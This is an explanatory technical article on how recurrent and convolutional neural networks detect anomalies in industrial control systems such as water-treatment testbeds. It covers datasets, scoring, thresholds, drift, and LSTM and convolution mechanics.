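# Recurrent and convolutional networks for anomaly detection in cyber-physical systems, and their opacity to human operators

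## What does an operator monitor in a cyber-physical system, and what is an anomaly?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by networked computers, which read sensors and command actuators. The usual examples are water works, power stations and chemical plants. The controllers, networks and screens that run such a plant make up its industrial control system (ICS). Every instrument delivers a new reading every second or so, and nobody can follow all of them at once. In anomaly detection, software does part of the monitoring and raises an alarm when the readings stop looking normal. Much of the research uses neural networks, mainly recurrent networks, which process the readings in order and keep a memory of earlier ones, and convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along the time axis. These networks can detect patterns that ordinary alarms miss, but their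 alarms don't come with a rule that the operator, the person in the control room who has to respond, could read and check.

### One control loop

The basic unit of a plant is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its parts. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or breaker, carries out the command. This changes the process, and the sensor measures it again. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

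The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore is a small working treatment plant that researchers built to study attacks on it. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) lists its instruments. At the intake, water enters a tank through a motorised valve, and a flow meter measures how much. A level sensor measures the depth of the water in the tank. A pump sends the water on to the next stage, and a second pump stands by in case the first fails. The controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a short control program over and over. If the water level rises past a threshold, the PLC closes the inlet valve. Whether the PLC starts the pump also depends on a tank two stages further on, as *Toward 'verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017) explains, so the control loops in a plant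 depend on one another.

*Improving SIEM for Critical SCADA Water Infrastructures Using Machine Learning* (2019) describes a much smaller laboratory rig, in which the PLC reads its sensors every tenth of a second, starts the filling pump when the tank drops below 1.25 litres and stops it at 9 litres. The water level therefore rises and falls repeatedly even when the system is healthy. Normal behaviour here is a repeating pattern in both the pump's activity and the water level, which no single value can describe.

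The operator supervises the control loop through a screen, the human-machine interface, which displays the readings and lets the operator change set points. A server called the historian stores the data; in SWaT, it logs each instrument once a second. Most of the time, the operator just watches the PLC control the valve.

Each sensor or actuator signal is a channel. Sensor channels mostly carry continuous quantities such as water level in millimetres, flow rate or acidity. Actuator channels mostly carry states such as open or closed, on or off. SWaT has 51 channels, 25 from sensors and 26 from actuators (Goh and colleagues' table lists one level sensor under actuators, presumably by mistake). Some actuator channels show little or no activity, because eight of the actuators are standby pumps, one pump did not run during the recording, and one did not exist yet. The data form a multivariate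 time series, in which each column holds the 51 readings from one second and the columns are in order of time. The eleven days of SWaT data contain 946,722 columns.

Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish the true state of a device from the value its sensor sends to the controller, and the command sent to an actuator from what the actuator then does. Most detectors in their survey work from the reported values and the commands, as does the operator. The reported value matches the true one until a sensor fails or an intruder falsifies its reading, and no channel records the resulting difference.

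### Readings that cannot all be true

Goh and colleagues tried to overflow the intake tank by sending the PLC a constant false level reading of 700 mm and keeping the outgoing pump off for twelve minutes. The reading had to be within the normal range because one above the upper threshold would have made the PLC shut the inlet valve, foiling the attack. The plant took nearly two hours to stabilize afterwards.

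The physics of the tank is a single equation. If *A* is the floor area, *h* the depth, and *q* the rate of flow in or out, then

*A* · d*h*/d*t* = *q*(in) − *q*(out).

As an invented but reasonable example, suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and water enters at 40 litres a minute while the pump is off. The level must rise by 20 mm a minute, or 240 mm over twelve minutes. During that time, the screen shows an open valve, an inflow of 40 litres a minute, a stopped pump and a level that stays at 700 mm. The operator has seen each of these four readings thousands of times, and each is well within its limits, but they cannot all be correct, because the level should have risen.

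The team also ran an attack in the opposite direction on a tank further down the line, raising its reported level to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The PLC responded to the apparent surplus by running the pump, and the real level fell below the low mark. If the attack had continued long enough, the tank would have run dry, damaging the pumps.

### The fixed-limit alarm

An ordinary industrial alarm would not have detected the falsified 700 mm reading. An engineer sets the lowest and highest acceptable values for a channel, and the control software raises an alarm or starts a programmed response when a reading leaves that range. Plants arrange these limits in layers. In the water tank used as the running example in *HyPLC* (2019), the PLC acts at levels inside the true safety thresholds, so the valve closes with a safety margin. Hazardous processes often also have a separate safety system that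 brings the plant to a safe state when readings cross preset thresholds. NIST notes that engineers have traditionally kept this system independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in one does not disable the other.

Fixed limits are inexpensive, work from the first day, and follow rules that anyone in the control room can state. If the sensor is sound and the water rises too far, the alarm sounds. But a fixed limit checks only one channel at one moment, so it cannot detect a wrong combination of readings across channels. It also reacts late to a slow drift, which may stay inside the range for hours. And because the alarm uses the same reading as the controller, anyone who falsifies the level for one also falsifies it for the other.

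Fifty-one pairs of limits mark out a box in a space of 51 dimensions. Normal operation fills only a thin region inside the box, because the physics and the control program tie the channels together. Any state inside the box but outside the thin region passes every limit. For the intake tank, an engineer could write the missing rule by hand from the equation above. Doing this for a whole plant is a great deal of work, because 51 channels make 1,275 pairs, even before considering larger groups or delays between cause and effect. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, say that researchers have turned to automated ways of finding such rules because of the process knowledge and engineering effort needed. A neural network instead learns the shape of the region from recorded data.

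### Fault, attack or maintenance

An anomaly is a departure from the normal pattern, whatever its cause. Luo and colleagues divide the causes into faults and attacks. Sensors can break or give false values, and moving parts suffer from abrasion and vibration, often in heat or damp. Faults can also occur in the control program. Luo and colleagues cite assembly lines where an unforeseen order of events in the PLC code can make objects collide.

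On July 30, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), warned of a significant increase in attacks on the PLCs of water utilities. It later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted in July alone, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists effects including flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) reports that some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and run their plants by hand.

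These incidents show that intruders reach the controllers. They are weaker evidence that plants need a detector for subtle anomalies, since many of the intruders simply changed passwords and network addresses, and an operator would notice losing contact with a PLC without a neural network. The case most like the falsified tank involved an organisation that told the FBI it had found discrepancies in its PLC programs across several sites.

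Luo and colleagues' two categories leave out a third cause, unusual but legitimate operation, such as a start-up, a new set point or a cleaning job. For example, the first release of SWaT's "normal" recording began while the plant was emptying a storage tank, a maintenance task. According to *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a web page from iTrust, the research centre that runs the testbed, the level reading changed for thirty minutes although there was no inflow or outflow. iTrust later issued a second version without that half hour.

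During the attack on the same tank, water flowed but the reported level stayed constant, whereas during the maintenance the level changed although no water flowed. Both events break the equation, and a detector that receives only the channels cannot reliably distinguish sabotage from routine maintenance. The maintenance schedule would distinguish them, but it is not a channel. An alarm from such a detector therefore indicates a departure from the normal pattern, and the operator still has to find out why it happened.

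### Why detectors learn normal operation

Far too few labelled examples of faults and attacks exist to build a detector by training a network to recognise each kind. In *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research*, Alqahtani and Hammoudeh (2026) count the shortage of labelled attacks and of data from real plants among the field's persistent problems.

Labelled recordings of attacks are scarce because most plants have never suffered a serious attack, no one can stage one on a town's water supply, and owners who have such recordings are reluctant to share them. Faults are more common, but somebody has to go back through the readings and mark when each one began. Labelling was straightforward for SWaT only because the team launched every attack itself and logged it.

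More examples of attacks would be of limited help, because a network that has learned to recognise thirty attacks may well miss the next one. Goh and colleagues treat the number of possible attack scenarios as infinite, since an attacker can vary the target, method and timing. Fung and colleagues write that the field prefers to train without attack labels because attack data are rare and hard to generalise from.

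Data from normal operation, by contrast, is plentiful because the historian records it around the clock. The usual detector therefore learns from a stretch of attack-free data and flags whatever does not fit that data.

"Normal" then means whatever the training recording contained. The SWaT plant started from empty, and its tanks took five to six hours to fill. If a network trains on those hours, it may accept a filling plant as normal at any time, but if they are left out, it may raise an alarm at the next start-up. Someone has to decide which is preferable, since that can't be determined from the data.

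### The main test data

Four sources of data come up again and again in this research.

| | Process | Channels | Normal data | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment testbed | 51 | 7 days | 4 days with 36 attacks (41 by another count) |
| WADI | Water distribution testbed | 123 | 14 days | 2 days with 15 attacks |
| Tennessee Eastman | Simulated chemical plant | 52 in the usual version | As much as the user simulates | 20 or 21 standard faults |
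| HAI (2020 and 2021 releases) | Boiler, turbine and water treatment rigs, linked by a simulator | 59, then 78 | 7 days, then 11 | 38 attacks, then 50, over 5 days each |

SWaT is among the most widely used. It has six stages, from raw water through chemical dosing and fine filtration to reverse osmosis, and produces about 19 litres of clean water a minute. The 2015 recording has seven days of normal operation followed by four with attacks. The attackers altered network messages between the PLCs and the supervisory computer for a few minutes to an hour at a time. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, 26 of them on a single sensor or actuator, while iTrust counts 41 and Fung and colleagues work with 32. In Liu and Paparrizos's (2024) benchmark, *The Elephant in the Room*, about 12% of the time steps in the SWaT series are anomalous, surely far more than in any real plant. This and other flaws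 in the data affect how far one can trust the published scores.

WADI comes from the same centre and extends the idea to a larger distribution network. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes some of the problems of working with real equipment. The centre had to remove readings from periods when the plant was unstable, and during a later run in 2023 staff held one flow at zero to avoid triggering a faulty sensor.

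The Tennessee Eastman process is older and exists only as a simulation. *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) presented it as a test case for control engineers, modelled on an industrial process in which gases react to form two liquid products. That version has 41 measurements and 12 valves. The commonly used recordings have the same number of measurements but 11 manipulated variables, sampled every three minutes, according to *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025). The standard anomalies are faults rather than attacks. *SensorSCAN* (2022) lists step changes, increased variability, a slow drift in the reaction, sticking valves and five faults of unknown nature.

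Because the Tennessee Eastman process is simulated, anyone can generate more data. One dataset contains 500 runs of each of 28 faults in each of six operating modes, 84,000 runs in all. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) keeps these runs separate from those in which the set point or operating mode changes. Few other datasets separate legitimate changes from faults so cleanly. Fung and colleagues modified a Tennessee Eastman simulator to falsify individual sensors and actuators, producing 286 artificial anomalies.

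HAI, a Korean testbed described in *HAI 1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), joins a General Electric turbine, an Emerson boiler and a Festo water treatment rig through a simulator of a power-generation system. The simulator is meant to make the signals of the three rigs depend on one another, and Yun (2021), a member of the team, says that precise simulation was not the aim. An automated operator waits until a controller has settled and then commands a new set point within the permitted range. These routine changes are part of HAI's normal data, so a detector that raises an alarm at every adjustment will score badly on it.

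## How does a network trained on normal operation raise an alarm?

A detector of this kind reduces the latest readings from the whole plant to one number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Published detectors use very different networks, but the steps around the network vary much less. The software scales the channels, cuts the stream into windows (stretches of recent readings) and trains the network on normal data. In service, it compares the network's output with the observed readings, combines the errors into a score, usually smooths the score, and applies the threshold. Almost every step has a setting that someone must choose, and these settings largely determine how often the operator gets false alarms and how long real ones take to arrive.

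### Scaling and windows

SWaT's channels come in millimetres, cubic metres per hour, microsiemens per centimetre, and codes for open and closed. Without scaling, a tank level of 800 would count for far more than a pH of 8. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2018) scales each channel, including valve and pump states, so that its lowest value in the training data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. *Multivariate Industrial Time Series with Cyber-Attack Simulation* (Filonov, Lavrentyev and Vorontsov, 2016), which uses a simulated plant for heating gasoil, subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a scaled value of 1 lies one standard deviation above average. The scaling factors come from the training data and stay fixed, because if the software recalculated them on live data, an extreme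 false reading would widen the scale and look less extreme.

Kravchik and Shabtai leave the first 16,000 seconds of SWaT's start-up out of the training data. *Time Series Anomaly Detection for Cyber Physical Systems in Secure Water Treatment*, a worked example from the software company MathWorks, drops 18,000 seconds. It also drops every channel with five or fewer different values, which leaves 25 sensors and no actuators. MathWorks explains that controllers switch pumps and valves all the time in normal operation, so those changes could cause false alarms. But the detector then misses an attack on a pump if the attack doesn't change any sensor reading, and MathWorks shows one such case in the SWaT data.

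The network receives one window at a time, and successive windows usually overlap. Luo and colleagues use the last 60 readings, or one minute of data, in their own demonstration. MathWorks uses 1,800 readings because SWaT's first tank fills and empties about every 30 minutes, and a shorter window would hold only part of the cycle. A one-minute window over all 51 channels contains 3,060 numbers.

### Forecasting and reconstruction

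Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, in many small steps to bring its output closer to the normal data. Kravchik and Shabtai set aside 20% of the normal recording for validation and stop training when the error on that part no longer falls. The method depends on the assumption that a network that does well on normal data will do badly on all other data.

A forecasting network receives a window of readings and outputs the next reading of every channel. When the actual reading arrives a second later, the software takes the difference. Kravchik and Shabtai first forecast long stretches but got better results with the single next reading. But a tank level hardly changes in a second, so a network can get a small error by repeating the last reading, without learning anything about the plant. To prevent this copying, *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020)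 leaves a gap between the window and the readings it forecasts, which is 50 seconds for SWaT.

The other common design, the autoencoder, is trained to reproduce the window it receives. The data must pass through a narrow layer, which might hold 100 numbers where the window has 3,060, so the network can't copy the window and must rely on regularities. If the level always rises at a certain rate when the valve is open and the pump is off, the narrow layer doesn't need to store the level at every second. When the readings break such a regularity, the narrow layer can't store the exception, and the reconstruction comes out closer to a normal window than to the real one. Luo and colleagues vary this design by having a CNN reconstruct a table that holds, for each pair among 20 sensors, the average product of their readings over the window. A large error then points to a pair whose relationship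 has changed.

Forecasting suits a plant with regular cycles, which is why MathWorks chose it for SWaT. It works less well for events that the past does not determine, such as an operator's decision to start a pump. An autoencoder handles these events better because its window already includes the start of the pump, so the network only has to represent the other readings that normally go with it. But the width of its narrow layer must be chosen carefully, because the network can copy anomalies if the layer is too wide and garbles even normal data if it is too narrow.

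Most of the industrial detectors in Luo and colleagues' survey use forecasting errors. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Alves, Pinho and Gouveia, 2026), which covers many fields besides industry, reports a trend towards reconstruction. The popularity of either method is only weak evidence that it works better.

An experiment in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) shows a more serious problem for forecasting. It tested TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, on SWaT without training it on the plant. The model forecast each channel using only that channel's last 100 readings. The error jumped at the start and end of an anomaly but fell to near zero in between, because once the window contained only anomalous readings, the model forecast similar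 ones. A much simpler method did far better by fitting one fixed description of normal data to the entire training set.

This is an extreme case, since the usual detector trains on the plant itself and uses the channels together. But the falsified tank level at SWaT creates the same difficulty for any forecaster. Once the level has read 700 mm for a minute, a network can forecast it accurately from the level alone by predicting 700 mm again. The error stays large only if the network has also learned to use the open valve and the stopped pump.

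### From errors to a score

Both designs produce an output *x̂*ᵢ for each channel *i*, which the software compares with the observed value *x*ᵢ. The squared error of the channel is

(*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

and the most common anomaly score is the mean over all *m* channels:

*s* = (1/*m*) · Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. An autoencoder's score usually also averages over the time steps in the window.

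In an example with three channels, each reading is expressed in standard deviations from its channel's mean. A pump that runs half the time has a value of 1 when it is on and −1 when it is off.

| Channel | Predicted | Observed | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Level | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| Pump | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mean is 0.82 / 3, or about 0.273, which exceeds the threshold of 0.15, so the detector raises an alarm. A fixed limit of 3 on the level would not raise one, because 1.9 is an ordinary level and is anomalous only given the readings before it.

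The mean has a weakness that three channels do not reveal. If the same errors occurred in a plant with 51 channels and the network predicted the other 48 perfectly, the score would be 0.82 / 51, or 0.016. In practice the other 48 channels have small errors of their own, and these can easily hide the one that matters. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore take the maximum. They first convert each channel's absolute error *e* into

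*z* = |*e* − μ| / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel's error. If the level's error averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 0.9 gives a *z* of 8, however many other channels there are. The drawback is that a single erratic channel can set off the alarm for the whole plant. Abdelaty and colleagues take a middle course, averaging within groups of sensors that share a controller and giving each group its own threshold.

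Abdelaty and colleagues found actuators too hard to forecast, partly because standby pumps hardly ever run. Their detector instead stores every combination of actuator states in the training data, 146 for SWaT, and flags any other combination.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to run the trained network on normal data it has not trained on and take a high percentile of the scores. Filonov and colleagues use the 99.9th percentile of the error distribution as a lower bound. A plant that produces one score per second produces 86,400 a day, so each day about 86 seconds of normal operation would exceed a threshold set at that percentile, and more than 14 minutes would exceed one set at the 99th. These seconds tend to cluster, so there are fewer separate alarms.

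A similar threshold is the mean of the normal errors plus some multiple of their standard deviation. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a multiple of 2.5. If the errors followed a bell curve, each multiple would correspond to a known rate of false alarms, but there is little reason to expect that they do. In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018) tested whether their networks' errors followed a bell curve, and every set failed the test.

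Choosing the threshold that best separates known anomalies from normal data requires labelled anomalies, which are scarce, as *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) points out. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), on a research reactor, tries percentiles from the 90th to the 99th and keeps the one with the best F1 score, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. MathWorks' software calculated a threshold of 2.44 from the training data, and the example then raises it to 6 by hand after plotting the scores for the attack recording, but in a real plant the threshold has to be set before the attacks happen.

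Kravchik and Shabtai use a statistical window test, which raises an alarm only when the largest *z* stays above a threshold *T* for at least *W* seconds. They tried values of *T* from 1.8 to 3.0 and of *W* from 50 to 300 seconds and chose those that worked best on the SWaT attacks, so these settings also depend on labels. A follow-up, *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), limits how many false alarms the chosen settings may produce on validation data. A plant could apply that limit without labelled attacks, because counting false alarms requires only recordings of normal operation.

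Kravchik and Shabtai also tried the cumulative sum (CUSUM), an older technique that adds up deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In principle, it can detect small but persistent errors. They found that it did worse than the window test, and it needed two settings for each channel rather than two in total.

### An adaptive threshold from NASA

A fixed threshold suits a system whose normal errors stay about the same size. Hundman and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could not assume this for spacecraft, whose behaviour changes with their surroundings and commands. Their 2018 method, a common starting point for later work, trains one LSTM per channel to forecast the next value from past values and the commands sent to the spacecraft. For each batch of data, it sets a new threshold from the last 2,100 smoothed errors, which cover 35 hours at one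 value per minute.

The software considers a series of candidates, each equal to the mean error plus *z* standard deviations, with *z* running from 2.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5. For each candidate it removes all the errors above the line and measures how much calmer the rest looks. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of

(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (*n* + *k*²).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, Δμ and Δσ are the amounts by which they fall when the errors above the line are removed, *n* is the number of errors removed, and *k* is the number of separate runs they form. A line that cuts off one tall, brief peak gets a high value, because removing a few errors lowers the mean and standard deviation considerably. A line low enough to cut off twenty ordinary bumps lowers them further, but it gets a low value because the *k*² term in the divisor is then 400.

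A pruning step then lists the error peaks from highest to lowest, with the largest normal error at the end, and checks for a clear drop between neighbours. In the paper's example, the peaks are 0.01396 and 0.01072 and the largest normal error is 0.00994, so the first drop is 23% and the second is 7%. With a required drop of 10%, the highest peak remains an anomaly and the other counts as noise.

Hundman and colleagues tested the method on 105 anomalies that engineers had documented for a satellite and the Curiosity rover. Without pruning, 48.9% of the detector's alarms were correct (its precision), and it found 84.8% of the anomalies (its recall). With pruning, which in these tests required a drop of 13%, precision rose to 87.5% and recall fell to 80.0%. This is a very good trade-off, but Hundman and colleagues call the precision figures overly optimistic because the test covered only the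 days around known anomalies. In a later pilot on more than 700 channels, false alarms were a major obstacle to wider use.

The method is also less suited to a control room than to a spacecraft. The spacecraft data arrived in batches of 70 minutes, so there was time to compare peaks before anyone had to act. Because the threshold depends on recent errors, an anomaly that lasts long enough becomes part of the history used to define normal.

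Many newer detectors set the threshold with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, large values. *FourStat* (2026) describes a version called peaks over threshold, in which the software fits a curve to the highest normal scores and uses it to calculate a threshold that a normal score should exceed only with a chosen small probability. The curve describes only the normal data used to fit it. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the curve to the top 2% of scores, recalculates it for each window and lets the threshold move by at most 5% at a time. The paper sets a target probability of 1% but does not present it as a guaranteed false alarm rate.

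### False alarms against detection delay

Networks often forecast sudden but normal changes badly, such as a pump switching on, and the score then spikes briefly. The usual way to dampen these spikes is to smooth the score with an exponentially weighted average. Each smoothed score is α times the latest score plus (1 − α) times the previous smoothed score, where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose α is 0.2, and the score in the three-channel example had been steady at 0.02 before it jumped to 0.273. If the jump lasts one second, the smoothed score reaches only 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.15, so there is no alarm. If the jump persists, the smoothed score rises to 0.07, 0.11, 0.14 and then 0.17, so the alarm comes on the fourth reading instead of the first. This three-second delay hardly matters in a water tank, but a smaller α, which suppresses longer spikes, also lengthens the delay.

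Requiring a run of high scores has a more obvious drawback, because the detection delay can't be shorter than the run. In the invented tank from earlier, where the water rises by 20 mm a minute, the real level climbs about 17 mm during a 50-second run and 100 mm during a 300-second run. The shortest attack in the SWaT recording lasts about 100 seconds, so a 300-second run can catch it only if its effects continue after the attack ends, as they often do. Kravchik and Shabtai count an alarm shortly after an attack as a detection, but it may come too late for an operator to prevent the damage.

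Abdelaty and colleagues measured this trade-off. Their detector already requires a run of 30 high scores, and they added a grace time that an alarm must outlast before it reaches the technician. A grace time of five seconds reduced false alarms on SWaT from 6.6 an hour to about 2, and the detector still found 33 of the 36 attacks. Twenty seconds reduced false alarms to about one an hour, but the detector found only 28 attacks.

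Window length has a less predictable effect. In Filonov and colleagues' simulated plant, lengthening the window from 30 to 120 readings raised precision from 45% to 78% and recall from 35% to 83%. At 180 readings, recall rose to 92% but precision fell to 59%. Because they also applied heavier smoothing to longer windows, it is hard to say which change made the difference. In *An Attention-Based Deep Generative Model for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2024), the best length was 90 readings. The right length probably depends on how fast the process moves, so a figure from one plant is at most a starting point for another.

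Some designs delay the alarm by scoring data in blocks. MathWorks' detector forecasts 300 seconds at once and gives the whole block a single score. The example lists a median detection delay of zero for detected attacks, because the software marks a flagged block as anomalous from its first second. In live use, it could not calculate the score until the block was complete, so the operator might wait up to five minutes for an alarm.

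Filonov and colleagues suggest letting the operator adjust the threshold, as a single control for reducing the number of false alarms. This is appealing because the operator is the one who has to deal with those alarms. But an operator who raises the threshold immediately notices that there are fewer alarms, and may never find out about the anomalies that no longer trigger one.

### When the plant changes

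All these settings depend on future normal operation resembling the training data. But plant equipment wears, staff replace valves, and production schedules change. The resulting gap between the training data and current normal operation is called drift.

Sensor readings drift even within the eleven days of SWaT. Abdelaty and colleagues found that one conductivity sensor ranged from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data and from 168 to 267 in the later recording. If the training range is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a reading of 168 becomes about −4, far outside the range the network trained on. In WADI, one flow meter's maximum rose from 2.3 to 3.3 cubic metres an hour.

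A threshold set on normal training data can raise false alarms on most later normal readings. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) set thresholds for five detectors at the 99th percentile of their scores on SWaT's normal training data, so about 1% of later normal readings should have exceeded them. Between 78% and 80% did for four of the detectors, but only 1.3% did for the fifth, so the false alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of detector. These results do not show what changed in the plant.

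For three of the four, anomalous readings still tended to score higher than normal ones, so the scores were useful but the threshold was in the wrong place. Updating the reference for normal errors with recent data made only one detector noticeably better at separating anomalies from normal data. Three changed little or got slightly worse, and the one that had been working well got much worse. This is a good reason to check whether a detector needs an update before recalibrating it.

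Abdelaty and colleagues use a second, smaller network to forecast how large the error should currently be, and the threshold moves with that forecast. They also retrain part of the main network whenever a technician marks an alarm as false. The retraining uses a small batch of readings that includes the false alarm, adjusts only the last layers for the affected group of sensors, and takes less than half a second. On SWaT, it cut false alarms from 1,251 to 645.

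That result depends on the technician being able to tell which alarms are false. If the technician wrongly dismisses a real attack, the same half-second of retraining trains the network to treat the attack as normal. Automatic updates carry a similar risk even if nobody makes a mistake, because an intruder who shifts a reading slowly enough could move the threshold along with it. The 2026 spacecraft detector limits how fast the threshold can move, which slows this down but doesn't rule it out.

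Full retraining on recent data is the more thorough option. Hundman and colleagues did it every three days. Each time, someone has to make sure that the new data is free of faults and attacks, which is harder in a working plant than in a testbed. Luo and colleagues list this upkeep among the main burdens of such detectors, because the plant needs people who can retrain and redeploy the network for as long as it is in use.

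## What do recurrent and convolutional networks compute, and how do they differ?

A recurrent network processes a window one time step at a time, while a convolutional network processes the whole window at once. Either kind can do the forecasting or reconstruction in a detector. In the best-known comparison on SWaT, convolutional networks detected more attacks and trained far faster, but recurrent networks did better in a later experiment on other equipment. Other design choices, such as how early a network combines its channels, can matter as much as whether it is recurrent or convolutional.

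### The memory in an LSTM

The simplest recurrent network computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from the current readings and the previous hidden state, using the same weights at every step. The hidden state can in principle carry information from any earlier reading, but such networks are hard to train. Training traces the error at the output back through the time steps, and each step multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.2% of the signal is left after 60 steps, so the network can hardly learn that a pump that started a minute ago affects the level now. If the factor is well above 1, the signal grows exponentially.

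The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a separate memory called the cell state, *c*, and three gates that control it. Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Ti-iLSTM*, give the standard equations. With the new content *g* on a line of its own, they are

*f*ₜ = σ(*W*₁[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₁) (forget gate)

*i*ₜ = σ(*W*₂[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₂) (input gate)

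*g*ₜ = tanh(*W*₃[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₃) (new content)

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ (cell state)

*o*ₜ = σ(*W*₄[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₄) (output gate)

*h*ₜ = *o*ₜ ⊙ tanh(*c*ₜ) (hidden state).

Here *x*ₜ is the list of current readings, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous step, and the square brackets join the two into one list. Training determines the weights *W* and the constants *b*. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, tanh turns it into a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A layer with 64 units has 64 entries in its cell state, its hidden state and each gate.

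Suppose one unit has learned to record pump starts. Its cell state is 0 while the pump is off. When the pump starts, the input gate rises to 0.9 and the new content is 0.8, so the cell state becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A second later, the pump's channel has stopped changing and the input gate falls back to about 0, so the unit adds almost nothing more to the cell state.

The forget gate then controls how long the record lasts. Despite the gate's name, a value of 1 means the memory keeps everything. If the gate stays at 0.99, the cell state is still 0.39 after a minute, but at 0.9 it shrinks to about 0.001. When the pump stops, the gate can drop to 0 and clear the record in one step.

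The output gate controls how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state, which feeds the forecast and the gates at the next step. Just after the pump starts, an output gate of 0.9 gives a hidden state of 0.56, and one of 0.1 gives 0.06. With the gate at 0.1, the record barely affects the forecast but remains in the cell state for later. This could be useful if the next tank takes a while to respond to the pump.

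The cell state also eases the training problem. On the direct path through the cell state, the training signal is multiplied at each step by the forget gate's value. At a value of 0.99, more than half of the signal remains after 60 steps. In a real trained network, the record of a pump start is usually spread over many units, and few units have a function as simple as this one's.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant of the LSTM, with no separate cell state and only two gates. The update gate sets how much of the old hidden state to replace with new content, so it controls both erasing and writing. The reset gate sets how much of the old state is used to compute that new content. A GRU has three sets of weights, compared with four in an LSTM.

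### Filters that slide along time

A convolutional filter is a small table of weights, with one weight for each channel *c* and each of the last *k* time steps. Its output at time *t* is

*y*(*t*) = *b* + Σ *w*(*c*, *j*) · *x*(*c*, *t* − *j*),

where the sum runs over all channels and over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1. The same weights apply at every position in the window, so a filter that responds to a pump start does so wherever in the window it occurs. If the pump's channel is 1 when it runs and 0 when it doesn't, a filter of length 2 with weights of 1 and −1 on that channel outputs 1 at each start, −1 at each stop and 0 the rest of the time.

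A filter can also combine channels. In the invented tank from earlier, the level rises by 20 mm a minute while the valve is open and the pump is off, or two-thirds of a millimetre every two seconds. A filter of length 3 could multiply the valve state (1 when open) by two-thirds and subtract the rise in level over the last two seconds. It would output 0 during normal filling and 0.67 if an attacker froze the reported level at 700 mm while the valve was open. It would need another weight to account for the pump. Training won't necessarily produce this exact filter, but it can produce a similar one.

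A convolutional layer applies many such filters in parallel, and their outputs become the input channels of the next layer. Between layers, the network usually sets negative values to 0. It may also shorten the sequence by pooling, which keeps only the largest of every few neighbouring values.

In a real tank, ripples and sensor noise would probably hide a difference of two-thirds of a millimetre, so the network has to compare readings that are further apart. The number of time steps that can affect one output is the receptive field. For a stack of layers without pooling, it is

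1 + Σ (*k* − 1) · *d*,

where the sum runs over the layers and *d*, the dilation, is the spacing between the readings that a filter combines. A filter of length 3 with a dilation of 4 uses the readings at *t*, *t* − 4 and *t* − 8. Four layers of such filters with dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 therefore cover 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 31 steps, while four layers without dilation cover only 9. To cover the 1,800 readings that MathWorks uses for SWaT's half-hour tank cycle, a network needs 900 undilated layers, but only ten if the dilation doubles each time.

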